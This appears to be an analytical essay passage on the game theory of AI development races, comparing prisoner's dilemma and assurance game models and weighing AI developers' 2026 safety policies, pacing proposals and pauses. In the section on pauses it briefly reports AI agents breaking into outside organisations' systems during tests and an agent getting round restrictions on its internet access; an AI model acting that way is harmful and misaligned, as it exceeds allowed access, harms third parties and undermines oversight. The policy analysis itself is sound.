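If haste makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78. The next table shows one example from each of the four ranges. The last column shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will be cautious before safety is the better choice.

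| p | T | R | P | S | Type of game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 1 | 1.20 | 0 | Deadlock: both prefer mutual haste | No level is enough |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Assurance game, haste risk-dominant | 82% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Assurance game, safety risk-dominant | 18% |

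In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A developer in this game has no reason to hurry if it trusts its rival to be careful, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would hurry even if it were certain of the rival's caution.

Han and colleagues derive the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 and call the range between them the "dilemma zone", because developers in this range tend to imitate hasty competitors even though all would earn more if everyone were safe. The threshold of 0.67 divides the zone into two parts that may need different policies. Below 0.67, a safety agreement has to make haste less profitable, for example through penalties, while above it, reliable information about what the rival is doing could be enough.

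More competitors make safety harder to sustain. With five teams, the threshold for risk dominance rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the threshold above which mutual safety yields a higher payoff than mutual haste stays at 0.33. Han and colleagues warn that enforcing safety below 0.33 would reduce social welfare, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

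The size of the prize appears in none of these conditions because it multiplies all four payoffs. It does so because a developer that suffers a disaster loses only what it has earned, so the loss grows in proportion to the prize. In the paper's version with shared risk, a disaster can take away a rival's earnings, but it still can't leave anyone with less than nothing.

### Raising the prize without multiplying the matrix

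In reality, a larger prize does not necessarily bring larger safety costs or a worse catastrophe. The full version of Han and colleagues' model includes each round's income and costs, which do not grow with the final prize. The table gives its results for a race of 100 rounds with an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an s of 1.5. In each round, a hasty developer has a 10% chance of being found out and losing that round's income.

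| Final prize | Mutual safety pays more than mutual haste if p is above | Hurrying against a safe rival stops paying if p is above | Safety is risk-dominant if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The range of disaster probabilities that produces a prisoner's dilemma widens from about 4 percentage points to 33 as the prize grows. At a disaster probability of 0.6, two developers face an assurance game when the prize is 100 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is 1,000. If the income and safety cost also grew tenfold, the game would not change. The widening levels off once the prize is so large that the income and safety cost no longer matter.

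*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows the same effect when the loss from catastrophe risk is fixed. Two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, while a country that keeps to the normal pace when its rival accelerates wins with a probability x below one half.

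Accelerating against a country at the normal pace raises the chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger, it is an assurance game. The table shows what happens with an x of 0.2.

| | A, B, c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 4, 2 | 6.8 | 7 | 5 | 3.2 | Assurance game |
| Only the winner's prize rises by 20% | 12, 4, 2 | 8.4 | 8 | 6 | 3.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
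| Only the winner's prize doubles | 20, 4, 2 | 14.8 | 12 | 10 | 5.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Everything rises tenfold | 100, 40, 20 | 68 | 70 | 50 | 32 | Assurance game |

In this model, R − P equals c, so the advantage of mutual caution over mutual acceleration doesn't depend on the size of the prize. But the temptation to accelerate grows with the prize. The normalized gain rises from 0.2 when the winner receives 12 to 1.4 when it receives 20.

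Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI may arrive in any round. If the countries respond to any acceleration by accelerating for good, the threat can sustain caution even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that income before AGI does not depend on either country's pace. Their condition for cooperation then simplifies to:

chance of AGI this round × (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

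Caution is sustainable with a winner's prize of 20 if AGI has less than a 42% chance of arriving in each round, but with a prize of 200 the chance must be below about 3%. The size of the prize therefore matters even in a long race, unless the harm from a catastrophe grows with it.

Raising the prize can also make mutual caution more attractive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Companies earn more in a round when both hurry than when both are careful, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and a company that suffers a disaster loses both its earnings and the final prize (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Two companies that are always careful can expect 59 each, compared with 68(1 − p) for two that always hurry, where p is the probability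 that a company suffers a disaster. Mutual caution therefore pays more if p is above 13%.

Both totals include 50 points from half of a final prize of 100. If only the prize rose tenfold, the totals would be 509 and 518(1 − p), and mutual caution would give the higher total when p was above about 1.7%. With more to lose, both companies benefit from being careful together even when the risk is much lower. This does not mean that either would be careful alone, because the temptation to win the whole prize also grows.

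### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Many people who call for faster AI development treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and dispute in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Their payoffs only rank the outcomes. A ranking is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, but not to calculate K or g, so it cannot show how strong the temptation to race is.

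Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify an AI race are also reasons to avoid one. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give a state a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a race could provoke a war between great powers or end in a loss of control over the AI. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. This conclusion depends on how likely war and loss of control are and how bad they would be compared with losing the race.

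*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts numbers on this comparison. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and both receive 0. A side that builds alone always gets there first, but has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is D times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than a mutual pause when:

p > 1 / (1 + D)

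The threshold is 50% if D is 1, 10% if D is 9, and 1% if D is 99. If the value of winning rose tenfold and the catastrophe stayed the same, a D of 99 would fall to 9.9 and the threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%.

How bad it is to lose does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses if both sides pause, but it does affect how sure each side must be that the other will pause. Suppose D is 9 and losing is as bad as winning is good. At a p of 12%, a side should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. At 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure, but that rises to 62% if losing is three times as bad. So when p is just above the threshold, a government that cannot verify what its rival is doing can take little reassurance from the race being an assurance game.

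*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a state that pauses takes maximum precautions but can still win later, as can its rival. Either state can therefore still lose under a mutual pause, which increases the temptation to race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

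For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds. Greater technological uncertainty means that moving faster does less to determine who wins.

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
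| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

If one state is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses but the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it.

C, the harm from a catastrophe, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so raising that value lowers C. In the first row, C is 5 and the states face an assurance game. If winning becomes ten times as valuable and the catastrophe stays as bad, C falls to 0.5 and they face a prisoner's dilemma.

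The scale for C is equivalent to the enmity scale in *Racing to the Precipice*, with enmity equal to the winner's advantage divided by 1 + C. For example, a winner's advantage of 1 and a C of 9 correspond to an enmity of 0.1, which the earlier model already allows. Roussel and colleagues present the possibility of a C above 1 as a departure from that model, but their new results must come from other changes, such as giving states only two choices and letting chance partly determine the winner.

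They also argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because experts, voters and governments increasingly see advanced AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. But this evidence concerns only the perceived danger, while the model depends on danger relative to the value of winning, and more capable AI could raise both.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, names five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust that others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the payoffs of the game: a higher R, a lower T, a higher S and a lower P. The list can be used to sort policies by the payoff they change. Joint research might raise R, for example, and penalties might lower T. But the paper has no formal model,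 and without numbers the list can't show whether a policy changes the payoffs enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Races in which developers can respond

In most of these models, developers choose a strategy once, but real developers can speed up or slow down as they learn about the technology and each other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that acquire knowledge over time. In each period, a state can deploy a technology or wait until it understands the risks better. If it deploys, it can choose a more powerful version or a safer one.

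Whether a close race is dangerous depends on enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state uses risky technology only if it catches up. When enmity is high and the trailing state is capable, it may take risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and catching up makes it more careful. In the version of *Racing to the Precipice* with known capabilities, by contrast, a larger gap always allows the leader to be safer.

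Stafford and colleagues also find that lowering the probability of disaster for each version of a technology can increase the overall danger, because it may encourage states to deploy a more powerful version. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the weaker state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of leadership are high, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within a certain range.

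The size of the risk also matters in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), where adding dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed v between 0 and 1. If the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. As in Powell's model, each firm cares only about its own earnings, but the situation gives it a reason to care about its rival's progress.

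Suppose both firms start level with safety research and the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever they are ahead of it. With a discount rate r, the two options are worth these multiples of current profit:

racing for ever = 1 / (r − α + β + λ)

keeping pace with safety research = 1 / (r − v(α − β))

Keeping pace is worth more than racing if λ exceeds (1 − v)(α − β), because the added risk of racing then outweighs the faster growth in profits. But a firm whose rival will race whatever it does also loses ground by slowing down, so racing stops being an equilibrium only if λ exceeds a higher threshold, (1 − v)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0. If λ is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, keeping pace is worth 0.40 and racing 0.34, but both are equilibria.

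The range between these thresholds resembles an assurance game. Below that range, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no dilemma, though the public might still prefer them to slow down. In the model, whenever both firms would prefer to keep pace from this starting point, they can sustain it, because each sees the other's capability at once and can respond before a cheating rival gets far ahead.

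Fudenberg and Koh divide every payoff by current profit, so doubling all profits does not change the results. This holds because the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. If the firms also cared about harm to society, they would keep pace more readily, but a fixed concern for that harm would matter less as profits grew.

The prisoner's dilemma returns if firms can hide their progress. In another version of the model, a new system earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a delay, so a firm can build a lead in secret. In the example with a λ of 0.9, the firms can sustain a common pace only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 of the time a racing firm takes to advance by one unit of capability. With a longer delay, each would race even though both would earn more by slowing down together.

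## What AI developers' conduct shows about their incentives

Models of AI races show which payoffs would make caution sustainable, but modelers have to assume what the payoffs are. Developers' accounts, policies and delays offer some evidence about the real payoffs. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic publishes detailed safety policies, and in October 2026 it filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must submit before selling shares to the American public.

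### Estimating a developer's payoffs

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to slow down while it improves its safeguards. The four payoffs could then stand for the following outcomes.

| Payoff | Developer | Rivals | Main gains and losses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Continues | Slow down | Longer lead and more revenue, but a risk of accidents | None, because the leading developers have never slowed down together |
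| R | Slows down | Slow down | Keeps its rank, earns some income later, faces less risk | None, for the same reason |
| P | Continues | Continue | Present revenue and present risk | Company accounts, though the risk is disputed |
| S | Slows down | Continue | Loses ground while rivals' models still pose a risk | Some, from delays by single developers |

P is the easiest to observe. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion.

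The difference between P and S is what a developer loses by slowing down alone. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so releasing a model late could be expensive. Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. If a delay reduced quarterly revenue by 10%, or $1.7 billion, and costs stayed the same, operating profit would fall by about 90%.

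In this example, the risk index, (P − S) / P, is 0.10 if the payoffs are revenue and about 0.91 if they are operating profit. The other ratios all require R or T, which nobody has observed, so the risk index is the only one that anyone can begin to estimate for a developer. It also has the weakest support in one-shot experiments.

Company accounts also leave out most of the danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The value of mutual caution, R − P, depends heavily on how likely such a catastrophe is and how much slowing down would reduce the risk.

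### Lead time as a yardstick

What a developer loses by pausing is easier to measure in time than in money. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of how capable models are. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 at the top of the index in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead it between then and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. A developer that paused for two weeks while its rivals continued would give up about 29% of a typical lead, and one that paused for a year would give up the equivalent of more than seven typical leads.

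Counting leads by company instead of by model changes the result. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead for 194 days in a row.

| Length of pause | In seven-week leads | In leads of 194 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 6 weeks | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 60 to 90 days | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.31 to 0.46 |
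| 4 months | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 year | 7.4 | 1.9 |

Some changes in the lead also reflect very small differences in score. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a new lead, even if it falls within the margin of error. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose from 150.0 to 161.3, or about 0.3 points a week. At that rate, a developer that paused for two weeks would lose 0.6 points of progress. Customers might not notice a difference that small, since the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3. Claude Fable 5 missed first place in June by 0.3 points, about one week's progress.

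Lead time is not very informative about a developer in second place, which has no lead but can still fall further behind. It also omits unreleased models. A two-week pause in training may delay a release by less than two weeks, because staff can do other necessary work during the pause.

The harm to a developer from pausing alone may also jump once the pause passes a certain length. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If a leading developer stopped for much longer than that while everyone else continued, its customers could get a better model for free. If all developers stopped together, none would lose rank, however long the pause lasted.

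### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to be cautious regardless of what its rivals did. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

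Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its commitments to delay now depend on the competition. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could greatly accelerate top research teams.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
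| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it lacks a significant lead are therefore nearly right, but they omit the case in the second row, where Anthropic promises to delay even without a lead, provided its rivals are careful. Game theorists would call this conditional cooperation. The policy contains no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, the situation in which a cautious developer would receive S.

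Anthropic justifies the change by the risk to the world, not by its own losses. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. On this view, pausing alone is worse than racing, both for the public and for the company. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling, but it could still be true. That depends on whether Anthropic's safety research and example reduce the danger more than its competition increases it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

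According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, abandoning the promise led many informed outsiders to conclude that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some to conclude that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. If rivals reached the same conclusion, Anthropic's new conditional promises would give them less reason to be careful.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on a limit to the rate of progress, and the third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without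 sacrificing commercial advantage". In the prisoner's dilemma, this corresponds to receiving the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) and avoiding the payoff for cooperating alone (S).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* has the full statement). He also promised to admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the idea too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce a company's sales without slowing its research.

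ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If every developer already had enough reason to hold back unsafe models, the AI race would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

These statements show that executives think about restraint in relation to their rivals, but agreeing in public requires almost no sacrifice. Admitting evaluators requires more and could help developers trust each other, but it does not slow anyone down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) adds that developers have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The leader in a race also has an interest in any agreement that preserves the current order, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf,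 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown.

### Pauses after security incidents

Developers slowed down in the summer of 2026, each for its own reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models in September after an agent got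 round restrictions on its internet access.

Cooperation with rivals is only one possible explanation. A company whose agents break into other organisations may face lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so it would want to stop them even if it had no competitors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic warns investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models.

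Suppose that continuing after an incident would cost a developer h, whatever its rivals did. In the matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this lowers T to 5 − h and P to 1 − h. If h is 2.5, the payoffs become:

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Continue** | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A selfish developer would now slow down whatever it expected its rival to do. If it expected its rival to continue, an h just over 1 would be enough to make it slow down. It would start again once better safeguards had reduced h, and an outside observer could easily mistake the pause for cooperation. A pause therefore shows that the developer thought continuing would be worse for it than falling behind, but not that it gave up anything for the common good.

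The two companies' pauses in the same summer add little evidence of cooperation, because both companies had the same reason to stop: they had trained agents that attacked systems they were not supposed to attack. Better evidence would be a company pausing because a rival had paused, or staying paused after its own reasons for pausing no longer applied.

### Delays without an incident

Anthropic's later delays are harder to explain in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls for a legal speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would also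 wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Six weeks is a large sacrifice when a typical lead is seven weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic therefore slowed down without waiting for all its main rivals to do the same, although its February policy did not require this.

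The delay still had private benefits. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the new model from theft. Preventing theft of its most valuable asset benefits a developer as well as the public, so we cannot tell from this delay which motive mattered more.

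Outsiders also cannot check the original schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the prospectus better evidence than an essay of what Anthropic expects to lose. Yeni Şafak quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But prospectuses list even remote risks, and this one doesn't indicate how large a loss Anthropic expects.

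An earlier delay may have been a bigger setback. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is about two and a half times as long as a typical lead. If his account is accurate, Anthropic accepted a considerable competitive loss, but he also has the most to gain from being believed.

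The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it almost worthless. He supposes that if six more generations of models were enough to reach dangerous capabilities, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

### From laboratory players to companies

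In most of the experiments, one person chose between two options for a modest sum of money, whereas a company's decision involves several people with different interests. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, requires approval from the board and a separate trust if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely control the company, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The personal values of a few people may therefore matter more at Anthropic than at most listed companies.

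In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) pooled 130 experimental comparisons of groups and individuals and found that groups generally competed more in mixed-motive situations. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, so payoff ratios seem to matter for groups too. It was also larger when the two sides could communicate freely. Communication may therefore help companies less than it helps the individuals in most experiments.

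Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, found that teams of two cooperated less than individuals at first but soon cooperated more as they gained experience. Developers meet repeatedly, so this result may be the more relevant one. Still, the laboratory teams had no shareholders and no commitments like the developers' promised $417 billion in spending.

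Investors are an obvious source of pressure, but the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the announcement. Thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI does more of the work of building AI. Investors who believe this would want the 14-day wait to stay short.

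Repeated dealings could reward caution in ways that a simple matrix misses. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. If caution attracts good staff, S is higher than a comparison of release dates suggests. Punishing a rival that secretly speeds up is harder, because competitors can see each other's products but not most of their training.

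Developers also cannot talk as freely as players in an experiment, who often make explicit agreements. Developers can publish essays and reply on social media, but an agreement to slow down might break competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to allow limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

Conditional promises are less likely to take effect when there are more competitors. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures. If each has an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all do is 64% with two competitors and 41% with four. Anthropic must also have strong evidence that they all meet it, which further lowers the chance that the promise applies.

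Finally, unlike participants in an experiment, developers have to guess the payoffs, so two executives with the same information could disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But executives compare several options before deciding, as did the participants who saw all eight of Gächter and colleagues' games, so temptation may matter to them too.

### Ratios or absolute stakes

There is a good argument for modelling a developer's commercial decision by its payoff ratios. A larger market raises both the profit from getting ahead and the loss from falling behind. If the two rise in proportion, a six-week delay is no harder to justify than before. Limited liability strengthens the argument, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 5% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion,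 but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $50 billion. If the company's value grows tenfold, so does that limit, so the prize and the shareholders' possible loss grow together when a catastrophe would cause more damage than the company is worth.

The public's loss, unlike the company's, is not limited to what the company is worth. Liability can make a developer pay for a moderate accident, but once the damages exceed what the company owns, further harm has no effect on its finances. Executives may still care about that harm, for moral reasons or because they and their families would suffer it too. In that case, as in the race models with a fixed loss, a larger commercial prize makes caution less attractive to them.

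Fixed debts give even investors a reason to care about absolute amounts. Anthropic's $417 billion commitment equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, but about six at the pace of the third quarter. A company whose revenue has grown enough relative to its debts can survive a delay that would once have ruined it, so a larger market could make it easier to be cautious. Higher stakes can therefore make a developer more cautious if its debts stay fixed, or less cautious if the harm from a catastrophe stays fixed.

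Governments may see the prize in yet another way. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". If only winning counts, even a short delay looks dangerous, whatever the size of the market.

Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. By September 2026, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's competitive position had also improved by then, so either the greater absolute danger or the stronger position could have made him more willing to slow down.

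Better evidence could come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic did so while its rivals kept releasing better models, the extension would be hard to explain by concern for its lead alone.
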